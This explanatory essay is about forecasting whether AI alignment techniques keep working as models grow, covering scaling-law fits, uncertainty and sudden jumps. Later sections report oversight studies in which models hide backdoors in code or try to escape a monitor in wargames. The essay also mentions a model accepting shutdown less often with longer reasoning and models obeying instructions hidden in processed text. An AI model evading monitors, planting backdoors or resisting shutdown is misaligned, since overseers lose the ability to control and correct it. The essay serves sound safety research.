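Once the team has a measure it trusts and some idea of what limits its checker, it can estimate whether larger models would help. To do so, it builds the checker at several sizes, plots the share of planted errors each version misses, and extends the trend to untested sizes. But careless testing can create a false trend, and very different curves can fit the same few results.

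### Designing the test

The team has to decide how to measure size. The simplest measure is the number of parameters (the model's weights). Another is training computation, which also depends on how much text the model learned from. A common estimate is 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of words or word pieces in that text. But companies often publish neither N nor D.

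In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used a general capability score instead. They collected the results of 77 open models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The score, a weighted average of these results, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models. Within each family of models, it rose steadily with the logarithm of training computation, so it can stand in for scale when a model's training computation is unknown.

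Ruan and his co-authors then studied a question much like the team's: whether two techniques for getting better answers to mathematics problems would keep helping as models improved. One technique has the model reason step by step, and the other also takes the most common of several answers. They fitted curves to 47 weaker models, and the curves predicted the results of 30 stronger ones well. The benefit of step-by-step reasoning grew much more with capability than the extra benefit of taking the most common answer. A capability score is less convenient for planning, though, because the team also has to forecast when models will reach a given score.

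If the horizontal axis shows parameters or computation, all the models should come from one family. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2024) defines a family as models that differ only in their number of parameters and amount of training data. If the team built its small checker on one company's model and its large checker on another's, a difference in training data could look like an effect of size. Choshen and colleagues found that the fitted curves often differed dramatically across the more than 40 families they studied. Borrowing part of the curve from another family sometimes worked well, but in one case the forecast for a 175-billion-parameter model was off by 37%.

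Choshen and colleagues call five models "a safe bet" for fitting a curve. Many open model families have only three to five sizes, which Ruan and colleagues consider too few for reliable predictions. A team with too few sizes can combine several families and plot results against a capability score instead of model size.

Each version also needs careful tuning. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained language models with 4 to 34 million parameters, tried random combinations of settings such as the learning rate, and fitted a curve to the best results at each size. With 4 combinations per size, they saw no curve. With 64, they saw one, but its forecasts were poor. With 256, the curve accurately predicted the results of models up to eight times larger.

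The smallest models needed the most tuning. About 8% of the combinations of settings came close to the best result at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million. If the team tries the same few settings at every size, its small checkers will probably fall further short of their best than its large ones, and the technique will seem to improve faster with scale than it does. Equal tuning should therefore mean getting each version equally close to its best, which takes more trials for the small ones. Those trials use little compute. When Lourie and colleagues increased the training data in step with model size, one run with a billion parameters took as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million. Their experiments were on ordinary pretraining, so a checker might need more or less tuning.

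The team should choose the settings on one set of documents and measure the miss rate on another. The settings that score best out of 256 trials do so partly by luck, so they will usually do a little worse on new documents.

Luck also affects training. A random seed determines a model's starting weights and the order of its training data, and Choshen and colleagues found that changing only the seed can change a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by up to 4%. They recommend training more sizes instead of repeating the same size with several seeds, because a new size also provides information about the shape of the curve. That is good advice for most of the budget, but the team still needs to know how large the random variation is, which it can measure by training one of its small models with about five different seeds.

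The baseline needs its own curve, measured on the same documents. Suppose the checker misses 50% of errors at one model size and 30% at a larger one, while the same models, simply asked to list errors, miss 70% and then 32%. The checker has improved, but its advantage has shrunk from 20 points to 2. Nearly all the progress came from the underlying models, and the technique may add nothing at the next size up.

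Finally, the team should leave the largest version out of the first fit. It should fit a curve to the smaller versions, write down a forecast for the largest, and only then test that version. If the forecast is badly wrong, the team has learned this with little effort. After this check, it can refit the curve with the largest version included.

Writing the forecast down first makes it harder to choose a more flattering curve afterwards. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* proposes doing this in two stages. Researchers record their data, measures and baselines before training, then record their final method after training but before they look at the test data. For a scaling test, the record should also include the form of the curve, the model sizes, how the team counts parameters and how it fits the curve. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of scaling studies, includes all of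 these in a checklist. Ruan and colleagues published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion parameters.

### Four kinds of curve

Let E(N) be the share of errors that a checker with N parameters misses. The simplest curve is a power law:

E(N) = aN^(−b)

Here a sets the height of the curve and b sets how fast it falls. Every tenfold increase in size multiplies the miss rate by the same number, 10^(−b). On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, a power law is a straight line.

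A power law eventually gets as close to zero as anyone likes, which is unrealistic if the technique can never catch some errors. Adding a floor, F, allows for this:

E(N) = F + aN^(−b)

Now only the part above the floor, F, shrinks by a constant factor. For the checker, F might be the share of errors that nobody could catch from the text alone, such as invented measurements.

Both curves fall fastest at the start and then slow down. Many real curves instead begin almost flat, while models are too weak to do the task at all, and fall later, as *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) points out. A sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, can represent this:

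E(N) = 1 / (1 + (N/M)^k)

M is the size at which the checker misses half the errors, and k sets how sharply it improves around that size. A sigmoid always stays between 0 and 1, as a miss rate must. Ruan and colleagues also used sigmoids, with their capability score in place of the logarithm of size.

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a more flexible curve made of several power laws joined smoothly together. With one join, or break, it is

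E(N) = F + aN^(−b) × (1 + (N/d)^(1/f))^(−cf)

F, a and b mean the same as before. The break happens around size d, and a smaller f makes it sharper. When N is much smaller than d, the bracket is close to 1 and the curve is an ordinary power law with a floor. When N is much larger than d, the bracket is close to (N/d)^(−c), so the excess falls with exponent b + c instead of b. After the break, the miss rate falls faster if c is positive, falls more slowly if c is between −b and 0, and rises if c is below −b. Each further break multiplies the excess by another bracket with its own c, d and f.

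In tests by Caballero and colleagues, this curve predicted results at larger scales better than four simpler curves did on most tasks. But with a single break it has six constants, so a team with five results can't determine them all. It is most useful to a team that has many results and can already see a bend in them.

### The planted-error example

Suppose the team tests its checker at three model sizes on 400 documents, each with one planted error. The checker misses 80% of the errors at 0.1 billion parameters, 60% at 1 billion and 46% at 10 billion. The team wants a miss rate of 30% or less, and it expects to have a model with 1 trillion parameters in a few years.

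Curve A has no floor and multiplies the miss rate by 0.75 for every tenfold increase in size. Curve B has a floor of 0.20 and multiplies the excess over that floor by two thirds. If n is the size in units of 0.1 billion parameters, the formulas are

A: E = 0.80 × n^(−0.125)

B: E = 0.20 + 0.60 × n^(−0.176)

| Parameters | Measured miss rate | Curve A | Curve B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 0.80 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
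| 1 billion | 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 10 billion | 0.46 | 0.450 | 0.467 |
| 100 billion | Not tested | 0.338 | 0.378 |
| 1 trillion | Not tested | 0.253 | 0.319 |

The standard error of a miss rate p measured on n documents is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 0.025 for the 10-billion version. Curve A is 0.010 away from the measured result and curve B is 0.007 away, so both fit well. However, only curve A meets the target at 1 trillion parameters. It reaches a miss rate of 0.30 at about 260 billion parameters, while curve B reaches it at about 2.6 trillion, ten times as many. If the target were 0.20, only curve A would ever reach it.

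Holding back the largest version to test the fit would not have helped the team choose between curves A and B. A power law through the first two results forecasts 0.45 for the third, close to the measured 0.46, but curve B would have passed the same check. A forecast one step ahead can succeed even when the curve is wrong about the floor, because a floor has little effect until the miss rate gets close to it.

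Three results almost never determine a floor. A power law with a floor has three constants, so it can usually go exactly through any three falling results that are levelling off. For sizes that are equally spaced on a logarithmic scale, with miss rates E₁, E₂ and E₃, the floor of that exact curve is

F = (E₁E₃ − E₂²) / (E₁ + E₃ − 2E₂)

For the checker, this gives a floor of 0.008/0.06, or about 0.13. If the largest version had missed four fewer of the 400 errors, its miss rate would have been 0.45 and the floor would have been zero. If it had missed four more, the floor would have been 0.23. Chance alone could easily shift the count by four errors in either direction.

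Other curves fit too. One with a floor of 0.35 that multiplies the excess above it by 0.53 at each step in size gives 0.80, 0.59 and 0.48 for the three tested sizes, each within one standard error of the result, and 0.39 at 1 trillion. A sigmoid fits slightly worse, giving 0.78, 0.63 and 0.44, and predicts 0.15 at 1 trillion. The sigmoid can't be dismissed just for being optimistic, since power laws A and B both give impossible miss rates, above 100%, when extended down to 10 million parameters.

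### How uncertain the forecast is

The same thing happens with much more data. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, studied the curves that AI developers use to plan large training runs. On artificial data, they found two curves whose fitting errors were both within 1% of the lowest possible. When they extended these curves to 300 times the computation in the data, the estimates of the computation needed to reach the same performance differed by a factor of about 75. On four real sets of training runs, they compared curves that fitted at least as well as the one the standard method had picked, and the factor ranged from 14 to 146. Some of this spread arose because the standard method had not found the best fit.

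Most software returns only the best curve, without showing that others fit nearly as well. Mlodozeniec and Frei recommend reporting the whole range of forecasts from curves that fit about equally well. They also developed a search method that is guaranteed to find this range, but it is still too slow for the more complicated curves. The team with the checker has few enough results to try many values of the floor, fit the other constants for each one, and keep the curves that stay close to the data.

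Another common method is the bootstrap. *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026) made 1,500 artificial datasets by drawing at random from its real training runs, with repeats allowed, and fitted a curve to each one. The middle 95% of the fitted values gave a range for each constant. With only three versions, the checker team has too few runs to draw from, but it can draw from the 400 documents at each size. A bootstrap shows how much chance affects the constants of one kind of curve, but not whether the team chose the right kind, so the team should repeat it for each kind that fits.

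Forecasts become less certain the further they extend beyond the data. According to *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026), an error in the exponent matters more with each further tenfold increase in scale, and an uncertain floor makes this worse because different combinations of floor, height and exponent can fit the data about equally well. Lourie and colleagues drew several independent samples of 128 training runs each and fitted a curve to each sample. The curves agreed near the data, but their floors varied widely. They concluded that an estimate of the floor is unreliable until the results have visibly begun to level off.

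The assumed floor can even decide which of two methods looks better at larger sizes. Lourie and colleagues compared two language model designs, pre-norm and post-norm, which differ in where they place the layers that keep the network's internal numbers in a manageable range. Pre-norm did better over the sizes they tested. When they gave each design its own floor, post-norm seemed likely to overtake pre-norm at some larger size, but with a shared floor, pre-norm stayed ahead. They preferred pre-norm, now the usual choice, because it was ahead where they had data and was easier to tune. A team comparing its checker with a baseline should be just as wary if the curves cross only at sizes it hasn't tested.

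### Choosing the next test

The checker team can learn most from a test at a size where the plausible curves are far apart, if it can afford the test. Curves A and B differ by 0.017 at 10 billion parameters, 0.040 at 100 billion and 0.065 at 1 trillion. A test at 1 trillion would settle the matter, but it requires the model the forecast is about. The natural candidate is therefore 100 billion, and whether that test is worth its cost depends on the decision it would inform.

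The number of documents matters as much as the size of the model. With 400 documents, the standard error at 100 billion would be about 0.024, and a team that chose the curve closer to the result would choose the wrong one about 20% of the time. With about 2,300 documents, the standard error falls to 0.010, which puts the curves four standard errors apart and reduces the chance of a wrong choice to about 2%. Getting the same separation from the existing 10-billion version would take about 14,000 documents, because the curves differ by only 0.017 at that size, and a difference that small could easily come from the random seed.

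Variation between random seeds also limits the larger test. If miss rates vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.02, the two curves are less than two standard deviations apart at 100 billion, even with 2,300 documents. More documents would hardly help, so the team would need to train the large version more than once to tell the curves apart.

If the miss rate at 100 billion turns out to be 0.378, exactly as curve B predicts, that would rule out curve A, the sigmoid and the curve with a floor of 0.35. It would not prove that there is a floor, because a power law that starts at 0.79 and multiplies the miss rate by 0.78 with each tenfold increase in size would still fit all four results. That power law gives 0.29 at 1 trillion, just inside the target. Testing the smaller versions on more documents would narrow the choice further at little cost.

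*Spend Less, Fit Better* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) automates this reasoning. Its procedure estimates how much each possible next run would reduce uncertainty at the sizes of interest, counting both the uncertainty within each plausible curve and the disagreement between curves. It divides this estimate by a measure of the run's cost, selects the run with the highest score, and recalculates after that run is done. On eight collections of existing experiments, the procedure often predicted the most expensive runs about as well as a curve fitted to all the data, for about 10% of the total cost.

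Curves fitted to the half of the runs that used the least compute were considerably less accurate, on average, than curves fitted to the half that used the most. Fitting to all the runs was also sometimes less accurate than fitting to a well-chosen subset, probably because the form of the curve was slightly wrong and the many small runs made it fit the large ones less well. A team with dozens of results from tiny models should check whether its forecast changes when it leaves out the smallest ones.

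The procedure is less reliable when performance changes abruptly at a size larger than any tested and the chosen curves do not allow for it. If the checker would suddenly improve at 300 billion parameters, a test at 100 billion might show no sign of this, and the team could drop a method that would have worked at the larger size.

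## How well extrapolations have held up

The checker team now has several curves that fit its results but predict different outcomes for larger models. Past forecasts give some idea of how far to trust them. Researchers have forecast training loss very accurately, but they have been much less accurate at forecasting performance on particular tasks, which is what the team's miss rate measures.

### Forecasting loss

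In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI described forecasting the model's final loss soon after training began. It fitted a power law with a floor to smaller runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation, and the forecast was very accurate. OpenAI also used runs with up to a thousandth of the computation to forecast how often GPT-4 would solve certain programming problems. Most of those forecasts were close, but they excluded the 15 hardest problems.

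Loss is easier to predict than a task score because it averages over millions of words and because training directly reduces it. A task score usually comes from far fewer questions, each marked right or wrong. If a model gives the correct answer to a multiple-choice question a probability of 30% and a wrong answer 31%, a slight improvement can change its answer from wrong to right. A much larger improvement, from 40% to 60%, may not change the score if the model already preferred the correct answer. Researchers forecasting accuracy therefore have to forecast the probabilities of the wrong answers too.

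People have drawn wrong conclusions even from loss curves. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that as developers get more computation, they should increase model size much faster than the amount of training text. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that both should grow at the same rate, which meant that GPT-3 and other early models had been trained on too little text. According to Lourie and colleagues, later work traced the disagreement to choices such as how to count parameters and whether to tune each model size separately. These choices matter most for small models, which people extrapolate from.

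A good loss forecast is also weak evidence about an alignment technique that changes the training data. Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that models with the same loss have the same abilities, whatever their size or design, but this holds only if the models were trained on the same data. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites work in which models with nearly identical loss performed substantially differently on tasks.

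### Forecasting performance on a task

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) provides the most direct evidence about task forecasts. It re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported predictable scaling. A simple curve linked the task score to the models' loss for 18 of them, or 39%. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, varied too much to show a clear curve, showed no trend, or improved suddenly.

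The 39% is the share of tasks that fit one simple kind of curve, so a different curve might have worked for some of the rest. It also comes from a single collection of models and tasks. But the tasks were well known, and the researchers did not have to search for unusual cases.

Small changes in the set-up also altered the results. Lourie, Hu and Cho used a conversational question-answering test to compare models trained on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama. When they measured loss on web text, the RedPajama models seemed to do better for a given loss. When they measured loss on computer code instead, the C4 models seemed to do better, even though the models and their answers were the same.

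Of ten tasks that appeared in two separate studies, three showed clearly different trends from one study to the other. Scores on a test of common sense rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in the other, which used more answer choices. A reading test showed no trend in one study because that study's models were too similar in loss.

Task scores are more predictable when researchers hold more of the set-up constant. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that in controlled experiments, accuracy often follows a simple power law in training computation. One thing to hold constant is post-training, which can change task performance substantially even when pretraining computation stays the same.

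The same three researchers, with two others, later tried to make better forecasts by training a small neural network on the records of 144 training runs, each with scores on 66 tasks (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*). The network uses the first 20% of a new run to forecast the task scores for the rest. Its forecasts were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for an S-shaped curve, even though the researchers gave the curve the true future loss. The network also gives a range that should contain about 80% of results, and 77.6% fell inside it.

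Hu and colleagues also tested the broken power law that Caballero and colleagues proposed. It did worse than the S-shaped curve on six of ten standard tasks. Both formulas had errors about four times as large on models with a different design and training data as on new runs of familiar models, so the broken power law's greater flexibility did not solve this problem.

For a team choosing between two methods, the ranking matters more than the exact score. Given the start of two runs, the network correctly predicted which would end up better 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the S-shaped curve and 50% for guessing. This is useful, but it requires someone to start the large run, which the checker team can't afford to do at 1 trillion parameters. The evidence also covers only tasks with a fixed set of answers. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* reports that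 nobody had tested the earlier methods on harder reasoning tasks such as graduate-level science.

### When larger models do worse

A trend can also point in the wrong direction. *Inverse Scaling* collected examples through a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, which received 99 submissions and gave prizes to 11. None won a prize in the top two grades, partly because the entries did not show convincingly that the failures would matter in the real world.

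Imitation of bad training data, as in the Codex example, is one of four causes that the organisers identified. The others are easiest to see in the winning tasks:

- **Strong habits from training.** Asked to repeat a sentence containing the misspelling "prios", larger models were more likely to correct it.
- **An easier task that looks similar.** Asked to round a number to two significant digits, some larger models rounded it to two decimal places.
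- **Misleading examples.** The prompt showed bets in which every sensible bet won and every foolish one lost. Larger models then approved of a foolish bet that happened to win.

Some of these trends soon reversed. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested the 11 tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. Performance still declined steadily with size on only four tasks. On six it fell and then rose again, forming a U shape, and on one it improved throughout. Adding one worked example to the prompt made the four declining trends U-shaped or flat.

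Wei and colleagues suggest that small models can do neither the real task nor the easier one, medium-sized models can do only the easier one, and large models can tell the two apart. They did not test this explanation. They also warn that the tasks were far from solved, since on several the largest model still did no better than the smallest.

A reversal is more dangerous when performance improves first and then gets worse as models grow. This happened on one prize-winning task, which tested whether models would obey an instruction hidden in text they were supposed to process. A team that had tested only the smaller models would have seen performance improving and gone ahead.

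An average can also hide a decline. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found that larger models did worse than smaller ones on between 3.9% and 11.3% of problems, depending on the benchmark. Larger models may have done worse on some of those problems by chance, but a technique that fails on a small group of serious errors could still look fine on average.

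More reasoning time can have a similar effect. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, gave models trivial questions surrounded by irrelevant mathematics. For example, a prompt might mention an apple and an orange, include statements about probability, and ask how many fruits that makes. Claude Opus 4 was right nearly every time with little or no reasoning, but only 85–90% of the time when told to reason at length.

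In a second version of the experiment, the researchers let models choose how long to reason, collected five answers to each question and sorted them by length. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest. This is weaker evidence that longer reasoning lowers accuracy, because a model may write more when it is already struggling with a question. R1 showed no such drop when the researchers controlled the length. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) also sorted answers by length and found that, with misleading material in the prompt, longer answers were less accurate on every benchmark it tested.

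Gema and colleagues also found that, with more reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being switched off less often on a safety test (47% of answers, down from 60%), while OpenAI's o3 accepted it slightly more often. Most of the other safety tests showed flat or noisy trends, and accuracy on standard arithmetic tests stayed high. Performance on the contest tasks, which had worsened with model size, hardly worsened with longer reasoning, so a result for one kind of scale may not apply to another. If the checker team plans to give its checker more time per document, it needs to test that separately.

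### Sudden jumps

Some techniques seem not to work at all until models reach a certain size. In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested the very simple alignment technique of asking a model not to rely on stereotypes. They used eight sizes of Anthropic model, from 0.8 billion to 175 billion parameters. In one test, a grandfather and grandson are trying to book a taxi, and the model has to say which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell.

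Larger models relied on stereotypes more unless they were asked not to, in which case the trend reversed. Ganguli and colleagues concluded that the ability to respond to this request appeared at 22 billion parameters. At 175 billion, combining the request with written reasoning reduced the bias score by 84%. A team that had tested only the five sizes below 22 billion could reasonably have dropped the idea.

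The technique could also overshoot. In a test about admitting students to a law school course, the largest model favoured white students by 3% without the request but favoured Black students by 7% with the request and written reasoning.

The size at which the technique starts to work varies between models. In *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024) got it to work on Phi-3, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, which shows that 22 billion was not a general minimum. On one of the tests, Phi-3 did better than Llama-2 models of up to 70 billion. Liu and colleagues credit Phi-3's safety training, but they compared models from different families, so other differences may have contributed.

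In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many sudden jumps come from the researcher's choice of measure. Their best-known example is addition. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, and mistakes in different digits are independent, then

probability that all n digits are right = pⁿ

A model that gets 50% of digits right gets a whole ten-digit answer right 0.1% of the time. This rises to 11% at 80% of digits and 60% at 95%. The score for whole answers seems to jump even though the score for digits rises steadily. The checker team could create the same apparent jump by counting an error as caught only if the checker finds the passage, names the mistake and explains it correctly.

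Changing the measure removes some jumps, as Schaeffer and colleagues argued, but not all of them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) scored models on two sets of exam questions by the probability they gave to the correct answer, instead of by accuracy. Performance still stayed flat until loss fell below a certain level, and then rose. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps and that others are real.

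Chance explains some sudden jumps in capability. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models to add numbers, using hundreds of random seeds, and tested them on longer numbers than they had trained on. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that had learned a general method and one that hadn't. The share of successful models grew gradually with size. But someone who trained only one model at each size could see a sudden jump, at a size that depended on the seeds.

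The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure. They also appeared when the researchers reset the last layers of a 0.5-billion-parameter language model and retrained it, 80 separate times, on a mixture that included exam questions. Some copies learned to answer in the required format, while others got almost nothing right. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, every copy learned the format. These experiments used small or partly reset models because training a very large model hundreds of times is too expensive, so it is unclear how much chance matters in the largest models.

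Zhao and colleagues found one abrupt change that chance could not explain. Models with fewer than three layers never learned to add longer numbers, but some with three layers did. A team testing models below such a minimum will see no progress, even with a better measure or more seeds. Once models reach the minimum, the team may still miss progress if it trains too few of them. If each run has a 20% chance of success, five runs will all fail about a third of the time.

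### When the better method changes with size

Teams often want to know whether their technique will beat the baseline on larger models, not just whether it will improve. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) tested this for optimizers, the rules that adjust a model's weights during training. Developers of several new optimizers had claimed that their optimizers trained models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard one.

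Part of the claimed advantage came from poor tuning of AdamW. On a model with 100 million parameters, better tuning alone could double AdamW's speed compared with a commonly used set-up. When every optimizer was carefully tuned, the best new ones were 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models below a billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. A team that assumed the advantage would stay constant would have greatly overestimated it for a large model.

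Other methods gain more as models grow. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) measured improvements in AI methods by how much more computation the older method would need to get the same result. They estimate that two changes account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023, and that both save more computation at larger scales. The changes were the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network, to transformers, the design behind today's language models, and the correction of Kaplan and colleagues' advice about model size and training text. Part of the estimate depends on extrapolation, so it shares some of the uncertainty of the other forecasts here.

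Suppose a new method is no more efficient than an older one on a run of 10¹⁸ operations, but its relative efficiency doubles with every hundredfold increase in computation. At 10²⁴ operations, the older method would need eight times as much computation to match it. A team that tested only the small run would see no benefit and might drop its best method.

Gundlach and colleagues also show that a method can seem to improve without limit against one older method and not at all against another. The checker team's baseline should therefore be the method it would use if it did not have the checker.

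*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another possible reason for the pattern. Researchers may have developed methods that work best at large scale because they were building larger and larger models. If so, alignment techniques chosen and refined only on small models may tend to work best on small models.

### When the rest of the training changes

A technique can stop working even if model size stays the same. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested a technique from an earlier study by Tice and colleagues, who had trained models on made-up documents about AI systems that behave well or badly. Documents about good behaviour made the models behave better, and documents about bad behaviour made them behave worse.

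OpenAI applied this to a model about the size of its o4-mini. During midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training, OpenAI trained one version on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI systems, another on the same number about badly behaved ones, and a third on neither. All three then went through OpenAI's reasoning training, which rewards correct answers to problems in mathematics, coding and similar subjects. The researchers left out safety training so that it would not obscure the effect.

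On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the three versions of the model still ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found. In ordinary conversations, the version trained on documents about good behaviour and the one trained on documents about bad behaviour did about equally well on most tests, and both did at least as well as the version trained on neither. On agentic tasks, all three had about the same average score. The amount of reasoning training mattered more than the documents.

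OpenAI says the effects tended to disappear after reasoning training. They also faded as the tests became less like the documents, so a team that had used only the original questions would have thought the technique still worked. The result doesn't rule out the general approach, because OpenAI tried only one set of documents at one stage of training. OpenAI suggests that more data, other kinds of documents or an earlier start might work better. Some weak-to-strong methods have also failed to transfer to a new setting, so developers should test a promising technique in the full training process before scaling it up.

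### Warning signs

Extrapolation can still be useful despite these problems, but a team that finds one should widen its range of forecasts or run another test before it commits. Most of the checks cost much less than training a larger model.

| Warning sign | Check |
|---|---|
| The forecast relies on loss, but the technique changes the training data | Measure the task itself at every size |
| The trend depends on the prompt, answer format or test documents | Repeat the smaller tests with two or three reasonable alternatives |
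| Scores stay near zero | Score each step separately, then train more seeds |
| Runs of the same size split into good and bad groups | Forecast the share of good runs as well as their scores |
| Larger versions do worse on some documents | Look for an easier task they may be doing instead |
| The lead over the baseline shrinks with size | Forecast the lead, and retune the baseline |
| The models have skipped later stages of training | Put one small version through every stage |
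| The plan relies on longer reasoning | Vary the reasoning limit, and include documents with irrelevant material |

The checker team can begin by splitting its existing results by type of error, which takes little effort. Suppose half of its 400 planted errors are arithmetic slips and half are invalid arguments. As size increases, the checker misses 75%, 42% and 16% of the slips, but 85%, 78% and 76% of the invalid arguments. The averages are still 80%, 60% and 46%, which fit a smooth curve. But if the miss rate for invalid arguments stays at 76%, the overall rate can't fall below 38%, even if the checker catches every slip. The checker would then never reach the 30% target, although curve A predicts that it will. With only 200 invalid arguments, the team can't yet tell whether that rate has stopped falling, so its next test should include many more of them.

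## Comparing the technique's growth with the problem's growth

The checker team has tested every version of its checker on the same planted errors. In real use, the checker will read documents written by a model that is also growing, and a larger model may make errors that are harder to find. The checker could keep improving on the team's test and still miss more errors every year.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, measured both trends together. They trained five OpenAI models of increasing capability to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to criticise summaries. Better models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise. People found flaws in more than 85% of the weakest models' summaries, but in less than 70% of the best models'. Even when people had found a flaw in a summary, the models were less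 likely to write a helpful critique of it if a stronger model had written the summary.

Stronger models were better at criticising their own summaries, because their skill as critics improved faster than the summaries became harder to criticise. Saunders and his co-authors see no strong reason to think this trend is fundamental. The trend was less clear on artificial tasks such as addition and sorting words, and they did not know whether it would hold if both the writer and the critic were trained with reinforcement learning.

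They also found that models detected flaws they did not explain. They compared two ways of choosing among several summaries. One used the model's own estimate of how likely each summary was to contain a flaw. The other used the model's written critiques, after people had judged whether the flaws they described were real and serious. The estimates led to better choices, and this advantage did not shrink as models got stronger. A larger checker might therefore detect more errors than a smaller one and still leave many of them out of its report.

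### Rating the overseer and the adversary

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game between an overseer and an adversary that tries to get past it. They rate both sides with the Elo system from chess, in which the difference between two ratings gives the chance of winning. If G is the overseer's rating and H is the adversary's, then

probability that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

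Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance. An overseer rated 400 points below the adversary wins one game in eleven, or about 9%.

The team had 15 language models play each game in both roles, so every model got two ratings per game. It compared these with the models' general ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. It expected a model's rating in a game, E, to depend on its general rating, g, as follows:

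E = E₁ if g is below g₁

E = E₁ + m(g − g₁) if g is between g₁ and g₂

E = E₂ if g is above g₂

The curve has two plateaus. Below g₁, a model is too weak to play properly, so small improvements make no difference. Above g₂, it already plays as well as the game allows, like an expert at noughts and crosses. Between g₁ and g₂, each extra point of general rating adds m points in the game. The researchers saw all three parts of the curve in a simple counting game, although some of the weaker models did not fit the curve well.

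An overseer can fall behind the adversary if it reaches its upper plateau first. That plateau has the same effect as a floor in the checker's miss rate.

The researchers then studied four games that resemble oversight more closely. In Mafia, a party game, a group tries to work out which member is secretly eliminating the others. In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a flaw in a program and another looks for it. In Wargames, one model plays an AI system trying to escape from a fictional company, another plays its monitor, and a third decides what happens.

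| Game | Overseers, as models improve | Adversaries, as models improve | Estimated success at a 400-point general gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Improve faster | Improve | 13.5% |
| Debate | Improve | Stay about the same | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hardly improve | Improve | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Improve | Stay about the same | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% success rate is almost no better than chance, since a judge who guesses is right 50% of the time, even though it makes Debate look much safer than the others. Wargames has a favourable trend but the lowest success rate, presumably because its adversaries start with a large advantage. Backdoor Code has the most worrying trend, but the stronger adversaries were only more likely to produce a flaw that worked, not better at hiding it.

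### Oversight in stages

The success rates in the table account for oversight in stages, which Engels and colleagues call nested scalable oversight. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one. Every stage has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage.

Suppose that each extra point of general rating adds one point to a model's game rating in either role, and that the game favours the overseer by 600 points when both models are equally capable. The team wants to oversee a model that is 800 points above its first overseer. In one stage, the adversary is 200 points ahead in the game and the overseer wins 24% of the time. With two stages, the gap in general rating is 400 points each time, so the overseer is 200 points ahead in the game. It wins each stage 76% of the time and both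 stages 58% of the time. Four stages give 68%, and adding more does not help, because each new stage is another chance to fail.

Adding stages helps in this example because the overseer's role in the game has an advantage. If neither role had an advantage, an overseer facing a 400-point gap would succeed 9% of the time with one stage and 6% with two. Engels and colleagues therefore recommend designing oversight so that the overseer starts with an advantage and gains more from extra capability than the adversary does.

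The estimates for real games are too uncertain to justify their decimal places. The models listed in the team's blog post, also called *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, span less than 300 points of general rating, so any figure for a 400-point gap extrapolates beyond the data. The post says that the chance of success falls quickly towards zero at gaps beyond about 1,000 points, although a judge in Debate could still sometimes succeed by guessing. The calculation also treats the stages as independent. If a model that passed one stage were secretly untrustworthy, every later stage would rely on a bad overseer. The adversaries were ordinary models told to play a part, and a model trained to deceive might do better.

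### Effort compared with the budget

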